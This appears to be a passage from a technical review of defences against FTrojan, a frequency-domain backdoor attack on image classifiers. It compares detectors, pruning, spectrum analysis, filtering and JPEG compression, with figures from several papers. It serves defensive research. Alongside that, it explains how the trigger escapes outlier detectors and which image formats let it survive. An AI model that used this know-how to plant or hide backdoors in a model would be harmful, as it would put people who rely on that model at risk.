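Chen and colleagues' Blend attack fits this explanation. With few poisoned images, its backdoor almost stopped working when the noise at test time was half as strong as in training. Wang and colleagues found that FTrojan also needs a minimum magnitude, but they appear to have trained a new network for each magnitude, so their experiment doesn't show how a network trained at magnitude 30 would respond to a trigger of magnitude 15. Giving such a network unblended images with the weaker trigger would test the explanation directly. If the network still assigned most of them the target label, the loss of strength couldn't explain STRIP's failure.

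On CIFAR-10, STRIP rejected 22.6% of triggered images, about twice the rate for clean ones, so the trigger probably survived in some blends. How often it survives depends on the blending weights, which Wang and colleagues don't state. They wrote their own version of STRIP and searched for the best boundary. If their version added the two images at full weight, the trigger would keep its magnitude of 30 and lose strength only where the software clipped pixel values above 255. The explanation that blending weakens the trigger would then be much less convincing.

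### Repairing the image or the network

Februus uses Grad-CAM, a method that shows which parts of an image influenced a prediction. Grad-CAM takes the feature maps from a late layer of the network, weights each one by its effect on the predicted class's score, and sums them into a coarse heat map. For older attacks, the hottest area is usually the trigger. Februus removes that area and fills the gap with a generative network. It assumes the trigger is not in the centre of the image.

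In Wang and colleagues' examples from ImageNet and PubFig, the heat maps of FTrojan's images look much like those of clean images, with slightly larger warm areas. A repeated trigger should have this effect. ResNet50's last feature maps have 7 × 7 cells for a 224 × 224 image, so each cell corresponds to one of the 49 blocks. Every block contains the same pattern, so the trigger doesn't make any one cell stand out.

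Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) changes the network instead of the image. The defender trains a teacher, a second network of the same design, on a small set of clean images. The defender then fine-tunes the backdoored network on clean images to match the attention in its intermediate layers to the teacher's. The table shows the effect of both defences on FTrojan.

| Defence and dataset | BA before | BA after | ASR before | ASR after |
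|---|---|---|---|---|
| Februus, GTSRB | 97.56% | 22.15% | 88.62% | 72.82% |
| Februus, CIFAR-10 | 86.42% | 10.60% | 99.55% | 76.73% |
| NAD, GTSRB | 96.47% | 96.33% | 98.46% | 98.15% |
| NAD, CIFAR-10 | 81.12% | 78.16% | 99.80% | 99.41% |

*BackdoorBench* combines the two changes in a defence effectiveness rate. When a defence lowers both ASR and accuracy, the rate is

$$\text{DER}=\frac{(\text{drop in ASR})-(\text{drop in accuracy})+1}{2}.$$

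A perfect defence against a perfect attack scores 1, and doing nothing scores 0.5. Februus scores 0.20 on GTSRB and 0.24 on CIFAR-10, which is worse than doing nothing. NAD scores 0.50 and 0.49, so it is no better than doing nothing.

Februus fails on clean images because it removes the hottest area of the heatmap, which is normally the object itself. Wang and colleagues add that filling large gaps seriously distorts the image. They kept the default settings, and removing a smaller area might have preserved more accuracy.

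The ASR after Februus is hard to interpret. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of 10.60% is about what a network would achieve by giving every image the same label. If the network assigned most of the damaged images to class 8, the ASR would be high even without a working trigger. Ruling this out requires knowing how many clean images the network labels as class 8 after Februus has processed them, which neither version of the FTrojan paper reports.

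For NAD, Wang and colleagues suggest that such a small trigger hardly changes the network's weights, so a clean teacher has little to correct, but they don't report comparing the weights. Small pixel changes can also leave large traces inside a network. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* found that WaNet produced prominent backdoor features despite its subtle warping.

The injection rate may explain part of NAD's failure. *BackdoorBench* tested four defences that fine-tune a network on clean data, including NAD, against attacks on CIFAR-10. As the injection rate rose, the ASR after defence first increased and then fell sharply. In one clean-label attack, the backdoored network already classified 99% of the fine-tuning images correctly at an injection rate of 5%, but only 92% at 10%. With so few errors to correct at 5%, fine-tuning would change the network little. FTrojan's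 default injection rate is also 5%, so NAD might work better against it at a higher rate.

### Recovering triggers that are not patches

Later methods try to reconstruct a wider range of triggers than Neural Cleanse. *UNICORN* (2023) applies the mask and pattern after converting the image into another representation with a reversible function $\phi$:

$$x'=\phi^{-1}\big((1-m)\odot\phi(x)+m\odot t\big).$$

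If $\phi$ converts the image to chrominance and then applies the block DCT, the mask for FTrojan's trigger needs only two nonzero values among the 1,024 coefficients of each chrominance block. A mask value of 0.1 and a pattern value of 300 would turn a coefficient $X$ into $0.9X+30$, which is close to FTrojan's change when $X$ is small. The attacks UNICORN covers include patches, Blend, photo filters, WaNet and the sine-wave attack SIG, which is the closest of these to FTrojan.

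BTI-DBF, another reconstruction method, separates the network's internal features into those that support correct predictions and the rest. It treats the rest as the backdoor's features and uses them to reconstruct the trigger. It doesn't assume the trigger is a patch, but it still has trouble with triggers that cover the whole image. *REFINE* (2025) shows that BTI-DBF reconstructs the BadNets patch well enough to clean the poisoned image. For Blend, the reconstructed trigger differs considerably from the real one, and the cleaning works poorly.

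*Checkerboard* (2026) reports a similar result for its clean-label attack, which uses a dense trigger across the whole image. BTI-DBF had clean images to work with but found no dominant target class on CIFAR-10 or the higher-resolution IN-100. MM-BD, which inspects a trained network for signs of a backdoor, also failed to detect the attack on either dataset, with a p-value of 0.99 each time. These results suggest that whole-image triggers remain hard to reconstruct, but they don't show how BTI-DBF or MM-BD would perform on FTrojan.

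### Pruning and fine-tuning

A defender who can't reconstruct the trigger can still try to disable the neurons that respond to it. Fine-pruning removes neurons in the last convolutional layer that stay mostly inactive on clean images (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026, *PASTA*). Qiao and colleagues found fine-pruning ineffective against their low-frequency trigger.

Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) looks for neurons whose disturbance has an unusually large effect. BAN also disturbs neurons, but it then fine-tunes the network under that disturbance instead of removing them. *BAN* compares the two on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet18:

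| Attack | No defence, BA / ASR | ANP, BA / ASR | BAN, BA / ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 93.37% / 99.41% | 93.16% / 2.13% | 92.26% / 2.04% |
| Blend | 94.60% / 100% | 94.17% / 97.24% | 92.61% / 1.04% |
| WaNet | 93.57% / 99.37% | 93.06% / 13.84% | 92.18% / 0.87% |

ANP almost eliminates the BadNets backdoor but leaves the Blend backdoor, whose trigger covers the whole image, nearly intact. This result uses ANP's original default settings, which may not suit Blend. BAN removes both backdoors, though it lowers BA by 2.0 percentage points for Blend. A whole-image trigger that evades one neuron-level defence can therefore still fail against another.

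*BackdoorBench* reports somewhat better results for ANP. Apart from a few attacks, ANP performed relatively well at all five injection rates from 0.1% to 10%. So did I-BAU, which makes the network unlearn inputs likely to act as triggers. Against SIG, ANP removed 328 neurons at an injection rate of 5% and 466 at 10%. Blend remained difficult for most defences on all four datasets. Many defences also performed considerably worse on Tiny ImageNet than on smaller datasets, so success on CIFAR-10 may not carry over to larger images.

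How easy a backdoor is to remove may depend more on the traces it leaves inside the network than on how its trigger looks. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) separated the features behind normal predictions from those behind the backdoor and measured how much the backdoor features raised the classification error. Attacks with prominent backdoor features, such as WaNet, were easier to defend against than attacks with weaker ones, such as an adaptive version of Blend. Measuring FTrojan the same way would help predict which of these defences would work against it.

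### Consistent predictions and sensitive frequencies

STRIP disturbs the image and checks whether the prediction stays the same. Newer detectors use other disturbances, some of which don't weaken the trigger. SCALE-UP multiplies the pixel values and checks whether the predicted label changes. Tripling every pixel turns a coefficient of $X+30$ into $3X+90$, so FTrojan's trigger would become stronger, except where pixels exceeded 255. *IBD-PSC* (2024) amplifies some of the network's parameters instead of changing the image, on the idea that the network's confidence stays high for triggered images but not for clean ones. On CIFAR-10, its detection scores were close to 1, the maximum, for BadNets, WaNet and BATT once the amplification reached 1.5, but none of these attacks adds a pattern in the frequency domain.

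TeCo, which Abbasi and colleagues include in their survey, compares predictions under different kinds of image corruption. It could work against FTrojan, because blurring should weaken the fine trigger much more than changing the brightness would, and TeCo is designed to detect such uneven effects.

One later detector has been tested on FTrojan directly, with good results. Hammoud, Bibi and colleagues (2023), in *Don't FREAK Out*, adapted the idea behind Grad-CAM. Instead of asking which areas of an image affect a prediction, their detector, FREAK, asks which frequencies do. It works in four steps:

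1. Calculate how much the score of the predicted class would change with the strength of each frequency in the image.
2. Keep the 5,000 frequencies with the largest values and summarise where they lie on the frequency map.
3. Compare this summary with the average for 32 clean images.
4. Flag the image if the difference is unusual compared with the differences for another 128 clean images.

FREAK was tested on ImageNet with a ResNet18, using 5,000 triggered and 5,000 clean images. CYO is the attack by Hammoud and Ghanem, and FIBA blends the low frequencies of a second picture into the image.

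| Attack | Triggered images caught | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| FTrojan | 100% | 1.39% |
| CYO | 99.25% | 1.56% |
| FIBA | 90.15% | 5.31% |
| BadNets | 96.60% | 2.73% |
| SIG | 84.51% | 4.74% |
| Blend | 9.11% | 3.91% |
| WaNet | 2.34% | 1.95% |

FREAK doesn't alter the network, so its drawback is that it flags some clean images by mistake. Against FTrojan, it flags a far smaller share of them than the 10.95% that STRIP rejected on CIFAR-10, although the datasets differ.

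The FTrojan trigger in this test was not the default one. Hammoud and colleagues list positions that imply a single transform of the whole 224 × 224 image rather than 49 small blocks. At magnitude 30, such a trigger should change chrominance by at most 0.54 levels and have a PSNR of about 59 dB, but they report 44.9 dB. Rounding during the colour conversion could account for most of the extra change, in which case the network may have learned a coarser pattern than they intended. They also give the injection rate as 5% in one place and 10% in another. The default trigger might be just as easy to catch, because it repeats in every block and changes the pixels more, but this experiment doesn't test it.

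FREAK caught fewer FIBA images because FIBA alters low frequencies, which a network also relies on to classify clean images. FREAK missed nearly all Blend and WaNet images, so a defender who doesn't know which attack to expect would also need another detector.

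## Finding the trigger in the frequency spectrum

FREAK measures how a trained network responds to each frequency. A defender can also search the spectrum of the images themselves. This requires no access to the network, so the defender can screen a training set before training.

FTrojan's trigger may be easier to find in an image's DCT coefficients than in its pixels. On a CIFAR-10 image, it adds 30 to four of the 3,072 coefficients, two in each chrominance channel. This changes nearly every pixel by a few levels at most, which is small compared with the normal differences between photographs. But the coefficient for a fine colour pattern is usually close to zero, because photographs contain little fine detail, so adding 30 may put it far outside its normal range.

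### The traces of older triggers

*CLEANN* (2020), which predates FTrojan, describes a defence for networks on small devices that divides each image into patches and applies the DCT to each patch. On average, images with a trigger had much larger high-frequency components than clean ones.

In 2021, Zeng and colleagues averaged the spectra of images carrying each of eight triggers, including the BadNets square, Blend's cartoon, a watermark, two kinds of nearly invisible noise and artificial facial features. All eight added strong high frequencies. The effect appeared on CIFAR-10, PubFig, and German and Chinese traffic signs.

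They trace these high frequencies to the way each trigger is made:

- **Small patches** have sharp edges, which contain many fine waves.
- **Large overlays** make neighbouring pixels less alike. Blend mixes two unrelated pictures, so the result has the edges of both. Invisible noise that covers the whole image consists mostly of high frequencies to begin with.
- **Artificial facial features**, such as a smile, come from a generative network that builds a large image by repeatedly enlarging a small one. The enlargement leaves high-frequency traces.

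### A detector trained on imitation triggers

Zeng and colleagues then trained a second network to recognise these traces. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger or have access to the classifier under attack. The method has four steps:

1. Collect clean images similar to those that need checking.
2. Copy each image and alter the copy at random by adding a white block, a coloured block, Gaussian noise or a shadow, or by blending in a faint second image.
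3. Apply the DCT to the originals and the altered copies.
4. Train the detector to tell the two groups apart.

The random alterations imitate the ways attackers insert triggers. None of the test triggers appeared in training. For CIFAR-10, the training set contained 50,000 clean and 50,000 altered images, and half of the 20,000 test images carried a trigger.

Across 20 combinations of trigger and dataset, the detector caught an average of 98.5% of triggered images. Detectors trained on the pixels without the DCT caught only 46%. The table gives the average for each dataset. The shares of clean images flagged can be calculated from the published accuracies because half of each test set was clean.

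| Dataset | Caught, DCT | Clean flagged, DCT | Caught, pixels | Clean flagged, pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 2.3% | 26.3% | 1.9% |
| GTSRB | 98.1% | 12.1% | 36.4% | 6–20% |
| PubFig | 99.5% | 1.4% | 79.1% | 66–68% |

The 1.4% for PubFig excludes the test with artificial facial features, in which the DCT detector flagged 12.1% of clean images. The pixel detector barely separated clean PubFig faces from those with triggers, despite seeming to do fairly well, because it also flagged about two thirds of the clean faces.

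False alarms matter more in practice than in these tests, because most images in a real training set are clean. If 5% of GTSRB's training images carried a trigger, a detector with the rates in the table would flag more than twice as many clean images as poisoned ones. At the same poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, about 70% of the flagged images would be poisoned. Deleting every flagged image would remove clean images making up about 11% of the GTSRB training set, but only about 2% of CIFAR-10's.

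Small images need a more complex detector. On CIFAR-10, a linear detector, which computes one weighted sum for each of the two possible answers, caught all the images with invisible noise spread across them but only 28.4% of those with a BadNets square. A network with six convolutional layers caught 90.5% of the BadNets images. For images more than 160 pixels wide, a linear detector was enough. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the traces are clearer in larger images because these have more high-frequency coefficients.

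The detector's accuracy also depends on which clean images it was trained on. A detector trained on CIFAR-10 was about 68% accurate on GTSRB, compared with 90% to 94% for one trained on GTSRB. The CIFAR-10 detector still caught at least 96% of triggered images, but it also flagged 63% of the clean traffic signs.

Zeng and colleagues then fine-tuned the CIFAR-10 detector with 100 clean GTSRB images and 100 altered copies. This raised its accuracy to 89–94% for six of the seven triggers. The exception was Blend, for which the share of triggered images caught fell from 96% to 46%. They attribute this to the large difference between the two datasets. On the Chinese traffic signs, fine-tuning with 100 clean images raised the share of Blend images caught from 86% to 92%. Accuracy there rose from 55–62% to 80–88%, depending on the trigger.

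This study predates FTrojan and did not test it. The closest trigger it tested was the invisible noise, which is also faint and covers the whole image. The linear detector scored perfectly on that noise, which suggests that an invisible trigger can still leave a clear trace. But the noise and the random alterations used in training probably disturb many coefficients at once, whereas FTrojan changes only four. A detector that relies on a general excess of fine detail could miss those four. Zeng and colleagues also showed that their detector had much more difficulty finding a smooth trigger designed to avoid high frequencies.

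### FTrojan's own anomaly test

Wang and colleagues did test whether a defender could find FTrojan in the spectrum, but with a different kind of detector. They assumed that the defender has only the poisoned training set and looks for images that differ from the rest. They converted the images from GTSRB and CIFAR-10 to the frequency domain, normalised the coefficients and used three standard methods to give each image an anomaly score:

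- **Isolation forest** repeatedly splits the images into two groups, using a random coefficient and a random cut-off each time. An image that ends up alone after few splits receives a high score.
- **A variational autoencoder (VAE)** is a network that compresses each image into a few numbers and reconstructs it from them. Images that it reconstructs poorly receive a high score.
- **COPOD** estimates how extreme each coefficient is compared with the same coefficient in other images, then combines the results into one score.

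The researchers ranked the images by score and counted the poisoned ones among those at the top. Since 5% of all images were poisoned, a random ranking would make about 5% of the top-ranked images poisoned. The actual share was about 5% to 6% in every setting they tried, so the three methods were hardly better than chance.

Wang and colleagues conclude that outlier detection in the frequency domain cannot find FTrojan. Their experiment supports this for methods that combine all the coefficients into a single score, but it doesn't rule out a trace in the coefficients the trigger changes.

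### Four coefficients among three thousand

An isolation forest, for example, can overlook a large change. With its usual settings, an image goes through at most eight splits in each tree. Each split has a 4 in 3,072 chance, or about 0.13%, of using one of FTrojan's four coefficients, so in about 99% of trees, no split on the image's path uses any of them. Even a split that does use one doesn't isolate the image, because FTrojan has shifted thousands of other poisoned images in the same direction.

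Variation between clean images is the problem for scores that add up evidence from every coefficient. The following example assumes that each trigger coefficient is normally distributed across clean images, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5. Neither version of the FTrojan paper gives a measured value, and the true one could be larger or smaller.

Under this assumption, a trigger of magnitude 30 shifts the coefficient by six standard deviations. A defender who knew which coefficient to check could use a cut-off of 15 and would misclassify only about one in 740 images, whether clean or triggered.

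Now suppose the defender doesn't know the band and uses a total score instead. The score divides every coefficient by its standard deviation, squares the results and adds them up. A clean image scores 3,072 on average. The trigger adds

$$4\times\left(\frac{30}{5}\right)^2=144,$$

which is less than 5% of the total. If the coefficients of clean images varied independently, their total scores would have a standard deviation of only about 78. The trigger would then stand out, and nearly half of the images in the top 5% would be poisoned.

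But the coefficients of a photograph tend to be large or small together. A picture of gravel has strong fine detail in many bands, while a picture of the sky has almost none. If this correlation raised the standard deviation of the scores to 1,500, another assumed value, the trigger would shift an image's score by only a tenth of a standard deviation. About 6% of the images in the top-ranked 5% would then be poisoned, in line with the published result. The calculation shows that a total score can be almost useless even when each trigger coefficient has moved a long way, though the match with the published result doesn't confirm the assumed values.

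The poisoned images also distort the normalisation. If the trigger adds 30 to a coefficient in 5% of the images, that coefficient's standard deviation over the whole set rises from 5 to 8.2. A typical triggered image is then only about 3.5 standard deviations from the average instead of 6. A defender can largely avoid this by measuring the spread with the median absolute deviation, as Neural Cleanse does, since a small group of extreme values hardly affects that measure.

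A better score for this purpose would be the single most extreme coefficient in the image, which the defender could find without knowing the trigger's band in advance. With a cut-off of five standard deviations, about 0.2% of clean images would exceed it, assuming normally distributed coefficients and an accurate measure of their spread. More than 99.9% of triggered images would exceed it in at least one of the four trigger coefficients.

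Real photographs, especially heavily textured ones, would produce more false alarms than this because extreme coefficients are more common in them than in a normal distribution. Comparing each coefficient with its neighbours in the frequency map could help, since texture usually raises a whole region while FTrojan raises isolated points. The result also depends heavily on the assumed standard deviation. If it were 20, the trigger would shift a coefficient by only 1.5 standard deviations, and even a defender who knew the band would misclassify about 23% of images.

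### Averaging blocks and images

Large images give the defender more evidence because FTrojan repeats the trigger in every block. A 224 × 224 pixel image has 49 blocks, so a defender can average the 49 coefficients for the same band. The trigger still adds 30 to the average, while the natural variation partly cancels out. If the blocks vary independently, the standard deviation of the average is

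$$\frac{5}{\sqrt{49}}\approx0.71.$$

Averaging increases the trigger's shift from six standard deviations to 42. Even if the standard deviation in a single block were 20, the shift after averaging would still be 10.5 standard deviations. FTrojan's default magnitude for images of this size is 50, which would make the trigger even clearer.

The blocks of a real photograph are not fully independent. A striped shirt or a wire fence can produce similar coefficients in neighbouring blocks. If $\rho$ is the average correlation between two blocks, the standard deviation becomes

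$$5\sqrt{\frac{1+48\rho}{49}}.$$

If we assume $\rho$ is 0.1, the standard deviation of the average is 1.7 instead of 0.71, and the trigger's shift is about 17 standard deviations. Averaging would still reduce the standard deviation, but by a factor of about 2.9 instead of 7.

The defender must keep the signs of the coefficients when averaging. Clean coefficients can be positive or negative, so they cancel in the average, but they would not cancel if the defender averaged their absolute values. The defender must also cut the image along the same 32-pixel grid as the attacker. Cropping a few pixels from the left side puts the defender's blocks out of line with the trigger.

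A defender with a whole training set can also average over images. If 5% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images carry the trigger, the average of each trigger coefficient rises by 1.5. With the assumed standard deviation of 5, the standard error of that average is only about 0.022, so the shift would be about 67 times as large. The default bands make this test easier because both have odd indices, so their coefficients change sign when the image is mirrored. Objects in photographs face left about as often as right, so the clean average should be close to zero. This is less true of traffic signs, so for those the defender could compare the average with those of neighbouring bands.

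Qiao and colleagues found a related effect in real images. They averaged the DCT spectra of 10,000 images from each of CIFAR-10 and CelebA. With FTrojan's trigger, the average spectrum had two spikes, one in the centre and one in the lower right corner, where the default bands lie. These averages show that the trigger leaves a distinct mark, but they don't measure how reliably a detector could find it in one image. The spikes would also be much weaker in the average over a poisoned training set, because most of the images would be clean.

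### Later tests of spectrum detectors

Later researchers tested Zeng and colleagues' detector, often called FTD, against newer attacks and got conflicting results. In *A Dual Stealthy Backdoor*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested it against their own attack, DUBA, which they designed to leave few traces in the spectrum. *3S-Attack* gives results for GTSRB and for Animal10, which has larger images, all of animals. The table shows the share of triggered images that the detector caught.

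| Attack | Gao and colleagues | *3S-Attack*, GTSRB | *3S-Attack*, Animal10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.72% | 100% | 99.08% |
| FIBA | 58.2% | 99.98% | 98.76% |
| WaNet | 68.95% | 6.11% | 4.36% |
| DUBA | 49.96% | – | – |
| 3S | – | 1.46% | 0.98% |

The detector may have found FIBA more easily in *3S-Attack* than in the experiments by Gao and colleagues because the trigger was stronger. On GTSRB, FIBA's PSNR was 30.2 dB in the experiments by Gao and colleagues but 14.6 dB in *3S-Attack*, which corresponds to a squared error about 36 times as large.

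That explanation doesn't work for WaNet, whose PSNR on GTSRB was about 31 dB in both papers. The two groups may have trained their detectors differently or used different cut-offs. Gao and colleagues don't report how many clean images their detector flagged, so their 68.95% is hard to interpret. Catching half of the DUBA images would be useful if the detector flagged 2% of clean images, but no better than chance if it flagged half of the clean images too.

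In *3S-Attack*, the detector flagged the same share of clean GTSRB images and 3S images, 1.46%, so it couldn't distinguish the two. The 3S trigger changes only 1% to 5% of the frequencies, and these form no regular pattern. The paper suggests that this is why a detector trained on more regular triggers doesn't recognise it.

FTrojan changes an even smaller share of the coefficients, about 0.13% on CIFAR-10, so the same detector might miss it too. But its trigger should be easier to notice than that of the 3S attack, because it adds a fixed amount to coefficients that are normally small in photographs. The 3S attack moves coefficients towards their values in a real image from the target class, so many of the new values should look natural. Neither paper tested the detector on FTrojan. Gao and colleagues call FTrojan's trigger visible in the frequency domain, but give no detection rate to support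 this.

In one direct test, a spectrum detector performed poorly on FTrojan images. Li, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression*, trained a linear detector on the strengths of an image's Fourier frequencies. The FTrojan images had first gone through a compression program adjusted to preserve the trigger's fine detail. The detector's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on clean and on triggered images, was 58.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. A detector trained on a different attack reached only 52.5% on the FTrojan images.

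This result provides little evidence about uncompressed FTrojan images, because compression changes both the trigger and the fine detail around it. The choice of features may also have made detection harder. The Fourier transform splits each of FTrojan's cosine patterns among several frequencies, and using only their strengths discards the sign that every copy of the trigger shares. Li and colleagues caution that even though this linear detector failed, detectors that adapt to the attack might still succeed.

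FREAK caught every triggered image in its test and remains the most successful published detector against FTrojan. It uses only the frequencies that most affect the network's prediction, so it avoids the main weakness of a general anomaly score, which gives irrelevant coefficients as much weight as those that activate the backdoor. Because FREAK needs the trained network, a defender cannot use it to screen a dataset before training.

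FREAK's success may not carry over to small images. Hammoud and colleagues tested it on ImageNet, with a trigger added in a single transform of the whole image. *Checkerboard* tested FREAK on CIFAR-10 against its own faint, high-frequency trigger, and the scores of clean and poisoned images overlapped substantially. The paper attributes this overlap to the trigger being too weak to produce the clear frequency anomaly that FREAK relies on. FTrojan's trigger is also faint and partly high-frequency, so testing FREAK against the default version of FTrojan on CIFAR-10 would show whether the same problem occurs.

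## Erasing the trigger by filtering, compression and augmentation

A defender can destroy a trigger without finding it first. Both of FTrojan's default patterns consist of fine detail, which weakens when an image is blurred, shrunk or saved as a JPEG. The figures for how much of each pattern survives blurs, JPEG compression, flips and crops are calculated from the DCT formula, and experiments on filtered and compressed images partly check them.

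### How much a blur leaves

A simple 3 × 3 blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. The weights are ¼, ½ and ¼ along each row, and then the same down each column. Along a row, FTrojan's pattern is a cosine wave that advances by an angle $\omega=\pi k/N$ from one pixel to the next. The blur turns it into

$$\tfrac14\cos(\theta-\omega)+\tfrac12\cos\theta+\tfrac14\cos(\theta+\omega)=\cos^2\!\left(\frac{\omega}{2}\right)\cos\theta.$$

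The blur weakens the wave without changing its shape. In a block of 32 pixels, it multiplies the wave's amplitude by 0.549 for $k=15$. Because the blur acts in both directions, it leaves 0.549², or about 30%, of the (15, 15) pattern. For $k=31$ the factor is only 0.0024, so less than a hundred-thousandth of the (31, 31) pattern remains. A trigger of magnitude 30 therefore shrinks to about 9 in the middle band and almost vanishes in the high band. A 5 × 5 blur with weights (1, 4, 6, 4, 1)/16 has the same effect as applying the 3 × 3 blur twice, so it leaves 9% of the (15, 15) pattern, a magnitude of 2.7.

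The effect on the backdoor depends on when the defender blurs the images. A blur weakens a photograph's own detail in band (15, 15) by the same factor as the trigger, so the trigger stands out from that detail as much as before. In principle, a classifier trained on blurred images could learn the weakened trigger just as well. In practice, it would probably learn it less well, because the network needs much larger weights to respond to such a weak signal, and rounding adds errors that the blur doesn't shrink.

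A network trained on unblurred images learns the trigger at full strength. If the defender then blurs images only at test time, a trigger reduced to 30% of that strength will probably be too weak to activate the backdoor. Blurring at test time should therefore stop the backdoor more reliably than blurring the training set.

### What JPEG removes

JPEG encoders commonly store one chrominance value for each 2 × 2 group of pixels. Averaging two neighbouring pixels multiplies a wave of frequency $\omega$ by $\cos(\omega/2)$. Averaging in both directions leaves 55% of the (15, 15) pattern and 0.24% of the (31, 31) pattern. A program that opens the file must enlarge the colour channels again. If it repeats each value, the coefficient at (15, 15) has only 30% of its original magnitude, and the rest of the surviving pattern moves to nearby bands such as (15, 17).

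The encoder also rounds the DCT coefficients of each 8 × 8 block to multiples of a step size $q$:

$$X' = q\cdot\text{round}\!\left(\frac{X}{q}\right).$$

With a quantization step of 20, a coefficient of 9 rounds to 0 and a coefficient of 11 rounds to 20. The example table in the JPEG standard has a step of 99 for the finest chrominance detail. The widely used encoder libjpeg reduces that step to 20 at quality 90.

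The remaining trigger is small compared with these rounding steps. After the colour averaging, the (15, 15) pattern is a checkerboard with squares one pixel wide on the half-size grid. Its squared changes add up to about 68, divided equally among four JPEG blocks, so no JPEG coefficient can change by more than $\sqrt{17}\approx4.1$. At FTrojan's larger magnitude of 50, the limit is still only 6.9. In smooth areas, where the photograph's own fine coefficients are close to zero, rounding to steps of 20 erases the trigger completely. In textured areas, a change of 4.1 sometimes moves a coefficient to the next step, so an irregular trace may survive.

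If these calculations are right, saving the poisoned images as ordinary JPEG files would destroy most of the trigger before training. FTrojan depends on a lossless format such as PNG, or on JPEG at unusually high quality settings.

### Flips and crops

Many training programs flip and crop images at random, a practice known as augmentation. A horizontal flip moves pixel $n$ to position $N-1-n$, where the wave has the value

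$$\cos\frac{\pi(2(N-1-n)+1)k}{2N}=(-1)^k\cos\frac{\pi(2n+1)k}{2N}.$$

For odd $k$ the sign changes, so a flip reverses both default patterns. If the program flips half of the images, the trigger adds 30 to a coefficient in half of the poisoned images and subtracts 30 in the rest. These changes cancel on average, so a classifier that computes a single weighted sum of the pixels would gain almost nothing from the trigger. A convolutional network can still learn the trigger from its pooled filter responses.

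Cropping shifts the pattern relative to the 32-pixel grid. Shifting the image sideways by $d$ pixels multiplies the trigger's coefficient on the original grid by $\cos(d\omega)$, apart from a small error from the pixels that enter at the edge.

| Sideways shift | Factor for (15, 15) | Factor for (31, 31) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 0.10 | −1.00 |
| 2 pixels | −0.98 | 0.98 |
| 3 pixels | −0.29 | −0.96 |
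| 4 pixels | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Shifting the image by one pixel reduces the (15, 15) coefficient by 90%, but the wave is still in the image at nearly full strength, in a different position. Cropping and flipping, unlike blurring, don't remove the wave, so they should make little difference to a network that pools its filter responses. The filter and compression experiments don't vary flips or crops, so they can't confirm this. Training the same network on the same poisoned images with and without augmentation would test it.

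### Filtering the training images

Wang and colleagues tested three filters on the training images of GTSRB and CIFAR-10. Their Gaussian filter is a blur like the one in the calculation, but they give only the window size, not the weights. The Wiener filter measures how much the pixels vary within each window and smooths flat areas more than busy ones. BM3D groups similar patches from across the image and removes weak detail that the patches don't share. Its parameter σ is the noise level to remove.

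| Filter | GTSRB BA | GTSRB ASR | CIFAR-10 BA | CIFAR-10 ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.63% | 99.25% | 86.05% | 99.97% |
| Gaussian, 3 × 3 | 90.81% | 8.45% | 69.72% | 26.38% |
| Gaussian, 5 × 5 | 89.20% | 6.40% | 53.21% | 19.48% |
| Wiener, 3 × 3 | 92.87% | 3.54% | 70.24% | 9.16% |
| Wiener, 5 × 5 | 89.79% | 3.08% | 61.04% | 5.84% |
| BM3D, σ = 0.5 | 92.31% | 4.42% | 82.34% | 15.84% |
| BM3D, σ = 1.0 | 91.53% | 10.82% | 81.40% | 19.33% |

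Every filter stopped the backdoor from working on most images. On CIFAR-10, the Wiener filter brought the ASR below the 10% or so expected without a backdoor. The Gaussian filter left an ASR of 26.38%, which fits the calculation that a 3 × 3 blur preserves about 30% of the (15, 15) pattern for the network to learn. The Wiener filter isn't linear and can remove a faint trigger from smooth areas while keeping strong edges elsewhere, which may be why the 3 × 3 version had both a lower ASR and a higher BA than the Gaussian filter.

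BM3D smooths more strongly at higher σ, yet the attack success rate rose with σ on both datasets. Chance differences between training runs could explain this.

Filtering caused a large drop in accuracy. Wang and colleagues measure the drop from a clean network's accuracy of 97.20% on GTSRB and 87.12% on CIFAR-10. The 3 × 3 Gaussian filter lowered accuracy by 6.39 percentage points on GTSRB and 17.40 on CIFAR-10, and the mildest BM3D setting lowered it by 4.89 and 4.78 points. The 3 × 3 Wiener filter caused the smallest drop on GTSRB, 4.33 points.

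Some of these losses come from the poisoning itself. Before any filtering, the backdoored CIFAR-10 network was 1.07 points less accurate than the clean one. Once a filter has erased the trigger, the network must also fit wrong labels on 5% of the images with no pattern to explain them, which may lower accuracy further. Training on filtered images with no poison would isolate the filter's effect, but the paper reports no such control.

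### Filtering and compressing test images

Qiao and colleagues trained the network on unprocessed images, then applied the same filters and JPEG compression to test images from CIFAR-10. The table compares FTrojan with a BadNets patch.

| Processing | FTrojan BA | FTrojan ASR | BadNets BA | BadNets ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.53% | 99.82% | 92.02% | 98.78% |
| Gaussian, 3 × 3 | 67.80% | 6.47% | 66.17% | 15.11% |
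| Gaussian, 5 × 5 | 45.03% | 3.25% | 39.81% | 6.88% |
| Wiener, 3 × 3 | 69.11% | 10.54% | 69.53% | 96.02% |
| Wiener, 5 × 5 | 49.20% | 5.28% | 52.18% | 90.81% |
| BM3D, σ = 0.5 | 87.34% | 15.84% | 87.39% | 98.44% |
| BM3D, σ = 1.0 | 86.40% | 19.33% | 86.03% | 94.07% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 89.22% | 9.36% | 88.98% | 97.85% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 79.66% | 8.58% | 78.84% | 92.59% |

The 3 × 3 Gaussian filter reduced FTrojan's ASR to 6.47%, compared with 26.38% when Wang and colleagues filtered the training images. This fits the prediction that blurring works better at test time, although the two groups used different networks. JPEG compression at quality 90 was enough to reduce the ASR to the level of a network without a backdoor, as expected from the rounding calculation, and it lowered accuracy by only 3.3 points.

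The BM3D figures for FTrojan don't count as independent confirmation. Both success rates match Wang and colleagues' to two decimal places, and both accuracies are exactly five points higher. Two separate experiments would be very unlikely to produce that result.

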